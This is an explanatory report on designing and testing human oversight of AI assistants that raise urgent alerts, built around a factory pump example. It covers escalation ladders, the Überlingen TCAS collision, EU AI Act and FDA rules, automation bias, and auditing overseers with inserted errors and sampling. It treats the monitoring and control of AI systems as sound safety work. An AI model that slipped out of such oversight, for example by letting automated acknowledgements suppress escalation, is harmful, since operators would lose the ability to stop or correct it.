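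Escobar and colleagues cite a hospital where frontline nurses largely ignored an automated score, and a randomised trial in which alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) describes a British hospital that sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid-response team. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients to 147 of 2,263. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that a team with time to respond might matter as much as the screening.

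The factory could copy Kaiser's use of a screener for its slower alerts. Kaiser's system gives up to 12 hours' warning and handles about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or roughly two per hospital per day. The maintenance inbox receives more than eight an hour at the middle threshold. If pump 3 will fail in 15 minutes and a screener spends three of them reading the message, everyone else has only 12 minutes left to respond.

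### When a person and a machine give opposite orders

Pilots have even less time to react when two aircraft are about to collide. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft independently of the controllers on the ground. If both aircraft on a collision course have TCAS, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call these instructions resolution advisories.

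On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and the captain ordered the descent. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, then issued instructions for the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending.

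The controller repeated his instruction, this time telling the crew to hurry. The crew acknowledged it without mentioning the TCAS advisory to climb, according to *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, a summary of the accident. The aircraft collided about half a minute after the first advisories. All 71 people on board died, according to the German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

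The crew noticed the conflict. In BFU's reconstruction of the last minute, someone in the Tupolev's cockpit says "It says climb" and someone says "He is guiding us down". They also had some reason to trust the controller. He said the other aircraft was ahead to their right, but the Boeing was ahead to their left. *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* argues that this may have made them think there was a third aircraft that TCAS couldn't see.

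They could not resolve that question in time, so they needed an existing rule on whom to obey. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the international rules were ambiguous and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers interpreted them differently. It also reports heavy criticism of Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller, so the unclear rules were only one of several causes.

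BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure was for the crew to follow the advisory without delay and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid the collision. The system also works only if every crew complies, because each aircraft's instruction is based on the other aircraft following its own.

TCAS is at level 4 on the scale of automation because it suggests one action and the pilot carries it out. But the rule BFU wanted leaves the pilot no choice but to follow the suggestion, so in practice TCAS is closer to automation. FlightGlobal quotes the report's description of TCAS as "semi-automatic". A company that describes its assistant as merely advisory should therefore also say what happens to an employee who ignores the advice.

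It would be wrong to conclude that staff should always obey the machine. TCAS coordinates both aircraft, has one narrow task and deals with situations in which there is no time to check. The assistant in the factory has none of the first two advantages, and often there is time to check. A sensible rule for pump 3 might be:

- A separate safety switch on the pump can always stop it, whatever anyone says.
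- If the technician is at the pump and disagrees with the assistant or with his supervisor on the phone, he decides.
- If nobody has reviewed the alert, the assistant may take only the holding action that the team agreed beforehand.
- Whoever acts first tells the others immediately.

Even a clear rule needs practice. A forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) reproduces a report of a near collision close to Bern in 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

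### An escalation ladder for pump 3

Hospital rules for urgent cases often require a stronger response as severity increases. At two hospitals described in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, a mildly abnormal score leads to more frequent observation, while the highest scores prompt an immediate call to the emergency team. The factory's rules also have to escalate an alert over time, because the first person to receive it may not answer.

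Suppose the assistant estimates that pump 3 will seize 15 minutes after the alert. A person needs two minutes to review the evidence on screen and three to shut the pump down safely. The latest time to start is therefore:

time until harm − review time − action time = 15 − 2 − 3 = 10 minutes

The technician and his supervisor are both on call, so each gets five minutes to answer.

| Minute | If nobody has answered | Time left before harm |
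|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alert the technician | 15 minutes |
| 5 | Alert the supervisor too, and keep trying the technician | 10 minutes |
| 10 | Reduce the load on pump 3, tell both of them, and call the plant manager | 5 minutes, longer at reduced load |

This ladder has no slack, because a supervisor who starts at minute 10 finishes at minute 15 only if nothing goes wrong. If the pump will seize at minute 12, she must start by minute 7, which leaves her only two minutes to answer. The team should therefore use the earliest plausible time of harm rather than the average. Adding the plant manager to the ladder before minute 10 would give each person 3 minutes and 20 seconds to answer, which might be too little for someone driving or asleep.

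Alerting the technician and the supervisor at once would save time, but each might assume that the other was handling the alert. It would also interrupt the supervisor more often. If the technician answers nine alerts in ten within his five minutes and a needless call to the supervisor costs $50, calling her every time adds an average of $45 per alert. With a fixed deadline, the time saved brings little benefit because no damage occurs before minute 15.

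If the pump were instead losing $200 a minute from the start, calling both people immediately would be better. If one alert in ten goes unanswered and nine in ten are correct, this would save an average of up to $90 per alert (0.1 × 0.9 × 5 minutes × $200 a minute). The alert should therefore go to people one at a time when the harm comes at a deadline, and to all of them at once when it builds up quickly from the start.

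A second person also helps only if she is likely to be available when the first is not. If each independently misses one alert in ten, both miss one in a hundred. But if a network fault blocks both phones during one alert in fifty, at least that many go unanswered, however conscientious the two people are. The supervisor's alert should therefore use a different channel, such as a siren or a landline. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* makes the same argument for hospitals, where a patient's rescue often depends on one member of the bedside staff raising the alarm.

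The holding action is to reduce the load at minute 10. If the pump then heats up half as fast, the remaining five minutes become ten, so harm comes at minute 20 and the plant manager has until minute 15 to start. A few minutes at reduced load might cost $500 in lost output, compared with $30,000 for a needless shutdown, so the assistant can take this step on much weaker evidence.

A holding action also has to work quickly and be safe. If the furnace needs the full flow of water, reducing the load on pump 3 could cause a worse accident. The engineers should check for this before they write the ladder. Some alerts have no safe holding action, and for those the factory needs more people on call or an automatic shutdown.

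For office messages, the holding action is often a delay. If an email demands an immediate payment, the assistant can prepare the payment but not send it. The company might have to pay a late fee if the demand is real, but it won't lose the payment to a fraudster.

Staff don't always follow a written escalation protocol. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* reports that staff at one hospital had fully followed theirs in only 12 of 144 serious adverse events (8%). They probably followed it more often in general, since these were all cases in which something went badly wrong. But the protocol often failed at its first step, with monitoring late in 81% of these events.

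### Answering, handing over and standing down

An alert should count as answered only when the technician accepts it, which means taking responsibility for the next step. Delivery and opening are not enough, because a phone can confirm delivery while its owner is asleep, and someone can open an alert without intending to deal with it. Automated acknowledgements must not count either. Microsoft's SRE Agent acknowledges an incident within seconds, and if the paging software treats that as a person's answer, it may never call anyone else.

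Accepting an alert should delay escalation only for as long as a review takes. If the technician accepts at minute 4 and has recorded no decision by minute 6, the assistant should call the supervisor, who then has four minutes to start. Kaiser's programme has a similar safeguard over a longer period: the remote nurse checks the record for a completed assessment rather than relying on a promise to see the patient. This confirms only that someone responded, since the recorded assessment can still be hasty or wrong.

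The assistant should treat a refusal as an answer. If the technician looks at the evidence and decides to keep the pump running, the assistant should not reduce the load at minute 10, as it would if he had not responded. It should alert him again only if something changes, such as a further rise in temperature. Everyone on the escalation ladder also needs the authority to make this kind of decision, which a standard user of the SRE Agent lacks.

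Handover is risky because two people can each believe that the other is in charge. When the supervisor takes over, her screen should show who has seen the alert, what they have done, what the assistant has done and how much time is left. The technician stays responsible until she accepts the handover. If he answers a minute after that, his screen should show her name and no working shutdown button. Otherwise, they might give the pump opposite commands. The same applies at a change of shift. Hvizdalova recommends a named owner for every important AI workflow, with the power to change or suspend it. This also gives staff someone to call when the escalation process goes wrong.

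Some companies hand difficult cases to outsiders. *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Meta has been testing contractors who take over phone calls that its assistant Muse can't complete. Some Meta employees warned that private information could reach call-centre staff by mistake. An outside engineer covering the factory's night shift needs to see the pump's temperature history but probably doesn't need access to the whole maintenance inbox.

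The emergency also needs a clear end, or the assistant's extra powers may become permanent. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking a person for approval after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. For pump 3, the assistant's authority to change the load should end as soon as someone takes charge. That person should record what they found and decide when to close the alert.

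The assistant should not restore the full load just because the temperature has returned to normal. The pump may be cool only because it is doing less work, and the fault may still be there.

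## What does the law require, and how can an organisation test its oversight?

The factory can mostly decide how to supervise an assistant that reports on its pumps. The EU's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for some other uses of AI, such as ranking emergency calls. The Act classes these uses as high-risk and divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

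### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mostly about design. In the amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
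- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An assistant's designers need to decide in advance what happens to the changes it has made when someone switches it off, such as whether the load on pump 3 stays reduced if the assistant had reduced it.

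Article 14's requirement on automation bias is modest, because being aware of the bias doesn't prevent it. Even the physicians trained in AI in the 2025 diagnostic trial did much worse with wrong advice than with sound advice. Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch or a minimum time for a review. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

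The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night worker who can see a recommendation but lacks the authority to refuse it would not qualify. The article doesn't define "support", but it would be sensible to include enough time to decide.

Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system on workers, an employer must tell them and their representatives.

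### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, or triage patients in emergency healthcare. Point 4(b) covers systems that make decisions about working terms, promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate workers, or allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or traits.

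Two pages of examples, the European Commission's *Essential Services* and the European Commission's *Employment*, show where the boundaries lie:

| What the system does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Alerts a call-taker that a waiting call seems life-threatening; the call-taker decides | High-risk |
| Prioritises emergency-department patients without assessing them clinically | High-risk |
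| Transcribes unclear emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside the category |
| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | Within the category but exempt |
| Allocates a law firm's cases using scores based partly on responsiveness to email | High-risk |
| Tracks parcels and reports problems only to the employee in charge | Outside the category |

These views could change because they reflect the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which the European Commission published for comment.

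A high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. As datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* explains, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also be a reason to exempt them. The cardiac-arrest tool in Copenhagen closely resembles the Commission's examples of high-risk systems, even though dispatchers were free to ignore it.

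The commander's display is exempt because it organises facts without assessing who needs help first. The trauma researchers tested a similar choice between informing and recommending. Software that detects keywords to help classify a call's severity is high-risk, while software that transcribes the keywords is not. A transcript that showed "not breathing" in large red letters would be hard to classify.

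No example describes an ordinary inbox assistant, but the parcel tracker is similar. An assistant that ranks a person's own email, or tells the technician about pump 3, would generally fall outside Annex III. But if the assistant sent alerts to whichever technician had answered fastest in the past, it would be allocating tasks based on individual behaviour, which could bring it under the annex. The annex's section on critical infrastructure could also apply if the pump supplied a town with water and the assistant served as a safety component.

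The Act also covers AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, so a factory that lets its assistant stop machinery should check those rules too. A separate duty to tell people they are dealing with AI already applies, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for internal assistants used by properly trained staff.

The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A private ambulance company could therefore install a dispatch tool in November 2027 and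 use it unchanged for years without having to follow the high-risk rules.

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Companies therefore have more time, but little official detail on what effective oversight involves.

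### Time-critical advice in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Congress exempted certain software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, published in 2022 and revised in January 2026, treats urgency as a reason for regulation. A doctor who has a minute to act may be unable to review why the software recommends a drug, and may simply follow the recommendation. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but software for time-critical decisions generally still counts as a medical device. This addresses time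 pressure more directly than the EU's list of uses does, because the same advice can be exempt or regulated depending on how long the doctor has to consider it.

The FDA has a separate category for software that flags urgent scans to radiologists. The software may notify a clinician about a scan, but it may not mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue. The usual reading procedure continues, so someone still reads the scans that the software misses, though perhaps later. Makers have to show that the triage is effective, for example with evidence that clinicians review flagged scans sooner.

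None of these FDA rules applies to ordinary office email, but a clinic that wants an assistant to rank patients' messages by medical urgency should ask the supplier whether the software is a regulated device.

### Can oversight rules do harm?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that such policies can make matters worse. People are often unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect. The promise of oversight still makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing the flaws and blame the front-line worker when the system fails.

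The claim about appearances has some support. The researcher Johann Laux said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human can't catch the system's errors, the trust is misplaced. Laux also cited Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

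The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers can correct a biased system. Its report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from an AI that discriminated by gender and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

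The experiment was about discrimination, so it can't show how often a technician would catch a false report of an overheating pump. Discrimination may be especially hard to catch one case at a time, because each recommendation can look reasonable while the pattern across hundreds is unfair. Messages that an assistant wrongly leaves unmarked are also hard to catch this way, because someone looking at one alert can't see them. The organisation has to check its records as a whole to find them.

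*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the AI Act's requirements besides human oversight, including risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain. The Act therefore doesn't depend on the overseer alone, which answers part of Green's objection, provided that companies don't use the promise of oversight to excuse weak testing.

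Imperfect oversight can also be worth having. If a technician catches some wrong recommendations and rejects few correct ones, removing him could leave the factory worse off. Green, who doesn't ask for people to be removed, wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit its case to public review. This is the strongest part of his argument, although a good emergency tool can't save anyone while it waits for approval.

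Laux describes the easy alternative, in which a company hands its overseer two sheets of paper about errors and bias and records that it has instructed them. He says the company would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions work, and he acknowledges that such tests are slow and expensive.

### Inserting known errors

If the technician accepts 98% of the assistant's recommendations, that rate alone doesn't show whether he is checking them. The same is true of approval rates for coding agents. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how well people tell right AI advice from wrong. Most of those studies tested novices, so a factory can't assume a published figure applies to its own technicians.

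It can instead insert recommendations that it knows to be wrong. If the technician catches 14 of 20, his catch rate is 70%. With so few tests, the true rate is uncertain. A standard 95% range, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is 0.7, n is 20 and z is 1.96, which gives a range of about 48% to 85%. With 70 catches in 100 tests, the range would narrow to about 60% to 78%. A colleague who caught 17 of 20 might be no better than the technician, so the factory should not rank the two on these results.

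Twenty tests may still be enough to decide whether the review is worthwhile. Using the earlier costs for pump 3, and assuming one recommendation in ten is wrong, a two-minute review costs an average of 0.9 × 2 × $200, or $360, per recommendation. If the technician also rejects 10% of correct recommendations, and each rejection leads to ten more minutes of damage, the average cost rises by $180 to $540. Catching every wrong recommendation would save an average of 0.1 × $30,000, or $3,000. The review therefore saves money overall if he catches more than 540 ÷ 3,000, or 18%, of wrong recommendations, and even the bottom of his range is well above that.

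The required catch rate depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong. If only one recommendation in 100 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would save $300 per recommendation, while the two-minute review alone would cost $396. In that case, the factory should stop reviewing every shutdown unless it has another reason to keep a person involved, such as a risk of injury.

The factory should also count how often he rejects correct advice, for the same reason that experiments measure both RAIR and RSR.

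Airports have used inserted errors for years to test their screeners. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), recommend pooling results to get a large enough sample, using a large, representative library of threats, and allowing for how hard each image is, since a screener could otherwise score well by being shown easy ones.

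The factory's tests need similar variety. Some should report a fault that doesn't exist, and others should report a real fault but recommend the wrong response, such as stopping a pump that cools the furnace. A few should be based on an old temperature reading. If every test used the same wording, the technician would learn to recognise the tests without getting better at judging the assistant.

People also tend to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Testing the technician with many wrong recommendations in one day would therefore probably overstate the share of errors he catches on a normal day. The tests should be infrequent and spread over several weeks. They will still make errors slightly more common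 than usual, which may keep him more alert.

A test must never stop a real pump or delay a real alert. The shutdown button should do nothing during a test, and the screen should show that the alert was a test as soon as the worker decides, before he sets off for the pump. Any real alert should cancel the test. Live tests will therefore mostly measure how people respond in quiet periods, so the factory should use a simulator to see how they cope when several alerts arrive together.

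Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Pooling the results across the team makes staff less likely to see the tests as a way to catch them out. There is also a legal reason for care, because an AI system that scored technicians on their catch rates or response times could fall under point 4(b) of Annex III, even if the inbox assistant did not.

### Sampling the unmarked messages

Inserting errors doesn't reveal which urgent messages the assistant failed to flag. To check for these, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged messages, without seeing the assistant's scores, and decide which were urgent.

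At the middle threshold, the maintenance inbox has 933 unmarked messages a day, of which 2 are urgent. A sample of 300 takes about 50 minutes at ten seconds each. The chance that it contains neither urgent message is:

(633 ÷ 933) × (632 ÷ 932) = 46%

Finding no missed urgent messages in a sample is therefore weak evidence that the assistant missed none. If it had missed seven that day, a sample of 300 would include none of them about one time in 15. If it had missed two, the reviewer would need to read about 724 of the 933 messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

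Several days of smaller samples are more useful. If the reviewer reads 300 messages a day, the chance of finding no urgent messages over five days falls to about 2%. After ten days, the reviewer should expect to have found about six among the 3,000 read, which scales to about 19 misses across all 9,330 unmarked messages. If the assistant also raised 180 correct alerts in that time, its estimated sensitivity is 180 ÷ 199, or 90%, with a plausible range of roughly 82% to 96%.

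The factory can find more misses for the same effort by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 133 messages a day fall in that band and 800 score lower. The reviewer could read all 133 and a random 100 of the rest, then count each urgent message from the second group as eight. The second group needs to be sampled because an urgent message might score very low, for example if it uses a nickname for a machine.

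After each breakdown, someone should also search the inbox for earlier messages about the machine and see how the assistant scored them. This tends to find the misses that did the most damage, but not those a technician noticed in time, so it can't replace the sample.

### Response times and drills

The factory should record when each message arrived, when the assistant raised the alert, when someone accepted it, when they decided and when the action was complete. The total time alone wouldn't show where the delay occurred. If the assistant takes six minutes to raise an alert, training technicians to answer faster won't shorten that delay.

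An average response time can hide long delays. If nine alerts each get an answer in one minute and the tenth takes 30, the average is 3.9 minutes, which is under a five-minute limit. The share of alerts answered within five minutes and the longest delays are more informative. As with the alarm-rate standards, the factory should look at busy periods separately.

If checking the evidence properly takes two minutes but most approvals take eight seconds, people probably aren't reading it. But an experienced technician may recognise a familiar fault at once, so the factory should check whether fast decisions also have a low catch rate before slowing anyone down.

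Drills test the parts of the system that daily work rarely uses. The factory could arrange for the technician not to answer and see whether the supervisor's phone rings at minute 5. It could disconnect the network to see whether the backup channel works, or have a new employee try to switch the assistant off. An hour without the assistant would show whether staff can still sort the inbox themselves.

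Ten successful drills in a row don't prove that the system is reliable. If it failed 26% of the time, it would still pass all ten about one time in 20. Drills are better at finding specific faults, such as an outdated phone number, than at estimating a failure rate.

They may also help people stay alert to rare problems. In later visual-search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short periods of retraining, with frequent targets and full feedback, helped people keep finding targets when targets became rare again. Searching images is a different task from judging recommendations, but a brief practice session with many wrong recommendations would be easy to try.

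Human oversight can be expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey figure that oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Pan argues that banks should find out where people catch serious problems and where they only add delay. His company sells software to businesses that want to automate, but the advice is sound. He also accepts that a checkpoint may be needed for accountability even if people rarely intervene there.

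### When to change a threshold

In the earlier cost table, moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches one more urgent message a day, worth $200, but adds 98 false alarms that cost $490. Managers will be tempted to make that change immediately after a serious miss, such as one that ruins a pump, but it is justified only if the incident shows that misses cost more than $490 on average or that the assistant misses more urgent messages than the factory believed.

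The factory should therefore write its rules for changing the threshold before anything goes wrong. The rules should name the person who decides and the evidence that person needs. A reasonable rule might be to review the threshold every three months, and also whenever the estimated sensitivity falls below 85% or the share of alerts answered on time falls below 90%. These numbers are only examples, and the real ones should depend on the consequences of misses and false alarms. A software update, a new supplier or a change in staffing should also trigger a review, since each can alter the results even if the threshold stays the same.

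Before switching to a new threshold, the factory should test it on saved messages that played no part in choosing it, since a threshold can fail on new messages, as the controller's did in the Medicaid study. The factory can then run the old and new thresholds side by side for two weeks, showing alerts from only one, and have someone label the messages that only one threshold flags.

To test its oversight, an organisation should log each alert's score and threshold, the software version, what the person saw, what they chose and what turned out to be true. The AI Act's minimum retention period of six months would be too short for a factory that has two serious pump failures a year, because the factory might delete the record of the first failure before the second occurred.

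If a drill shows that the technician can't stop the assistant, the factory should immediately withdraw the assistant's power to act until someone fixes the fault. If staff catch very few wrong recommendations, another approval button is unlikely to help. A limit that the assistant can't override, such as a ban on stopping any pump that cools the furnace, would protect the factory even when nobody is paying attention.
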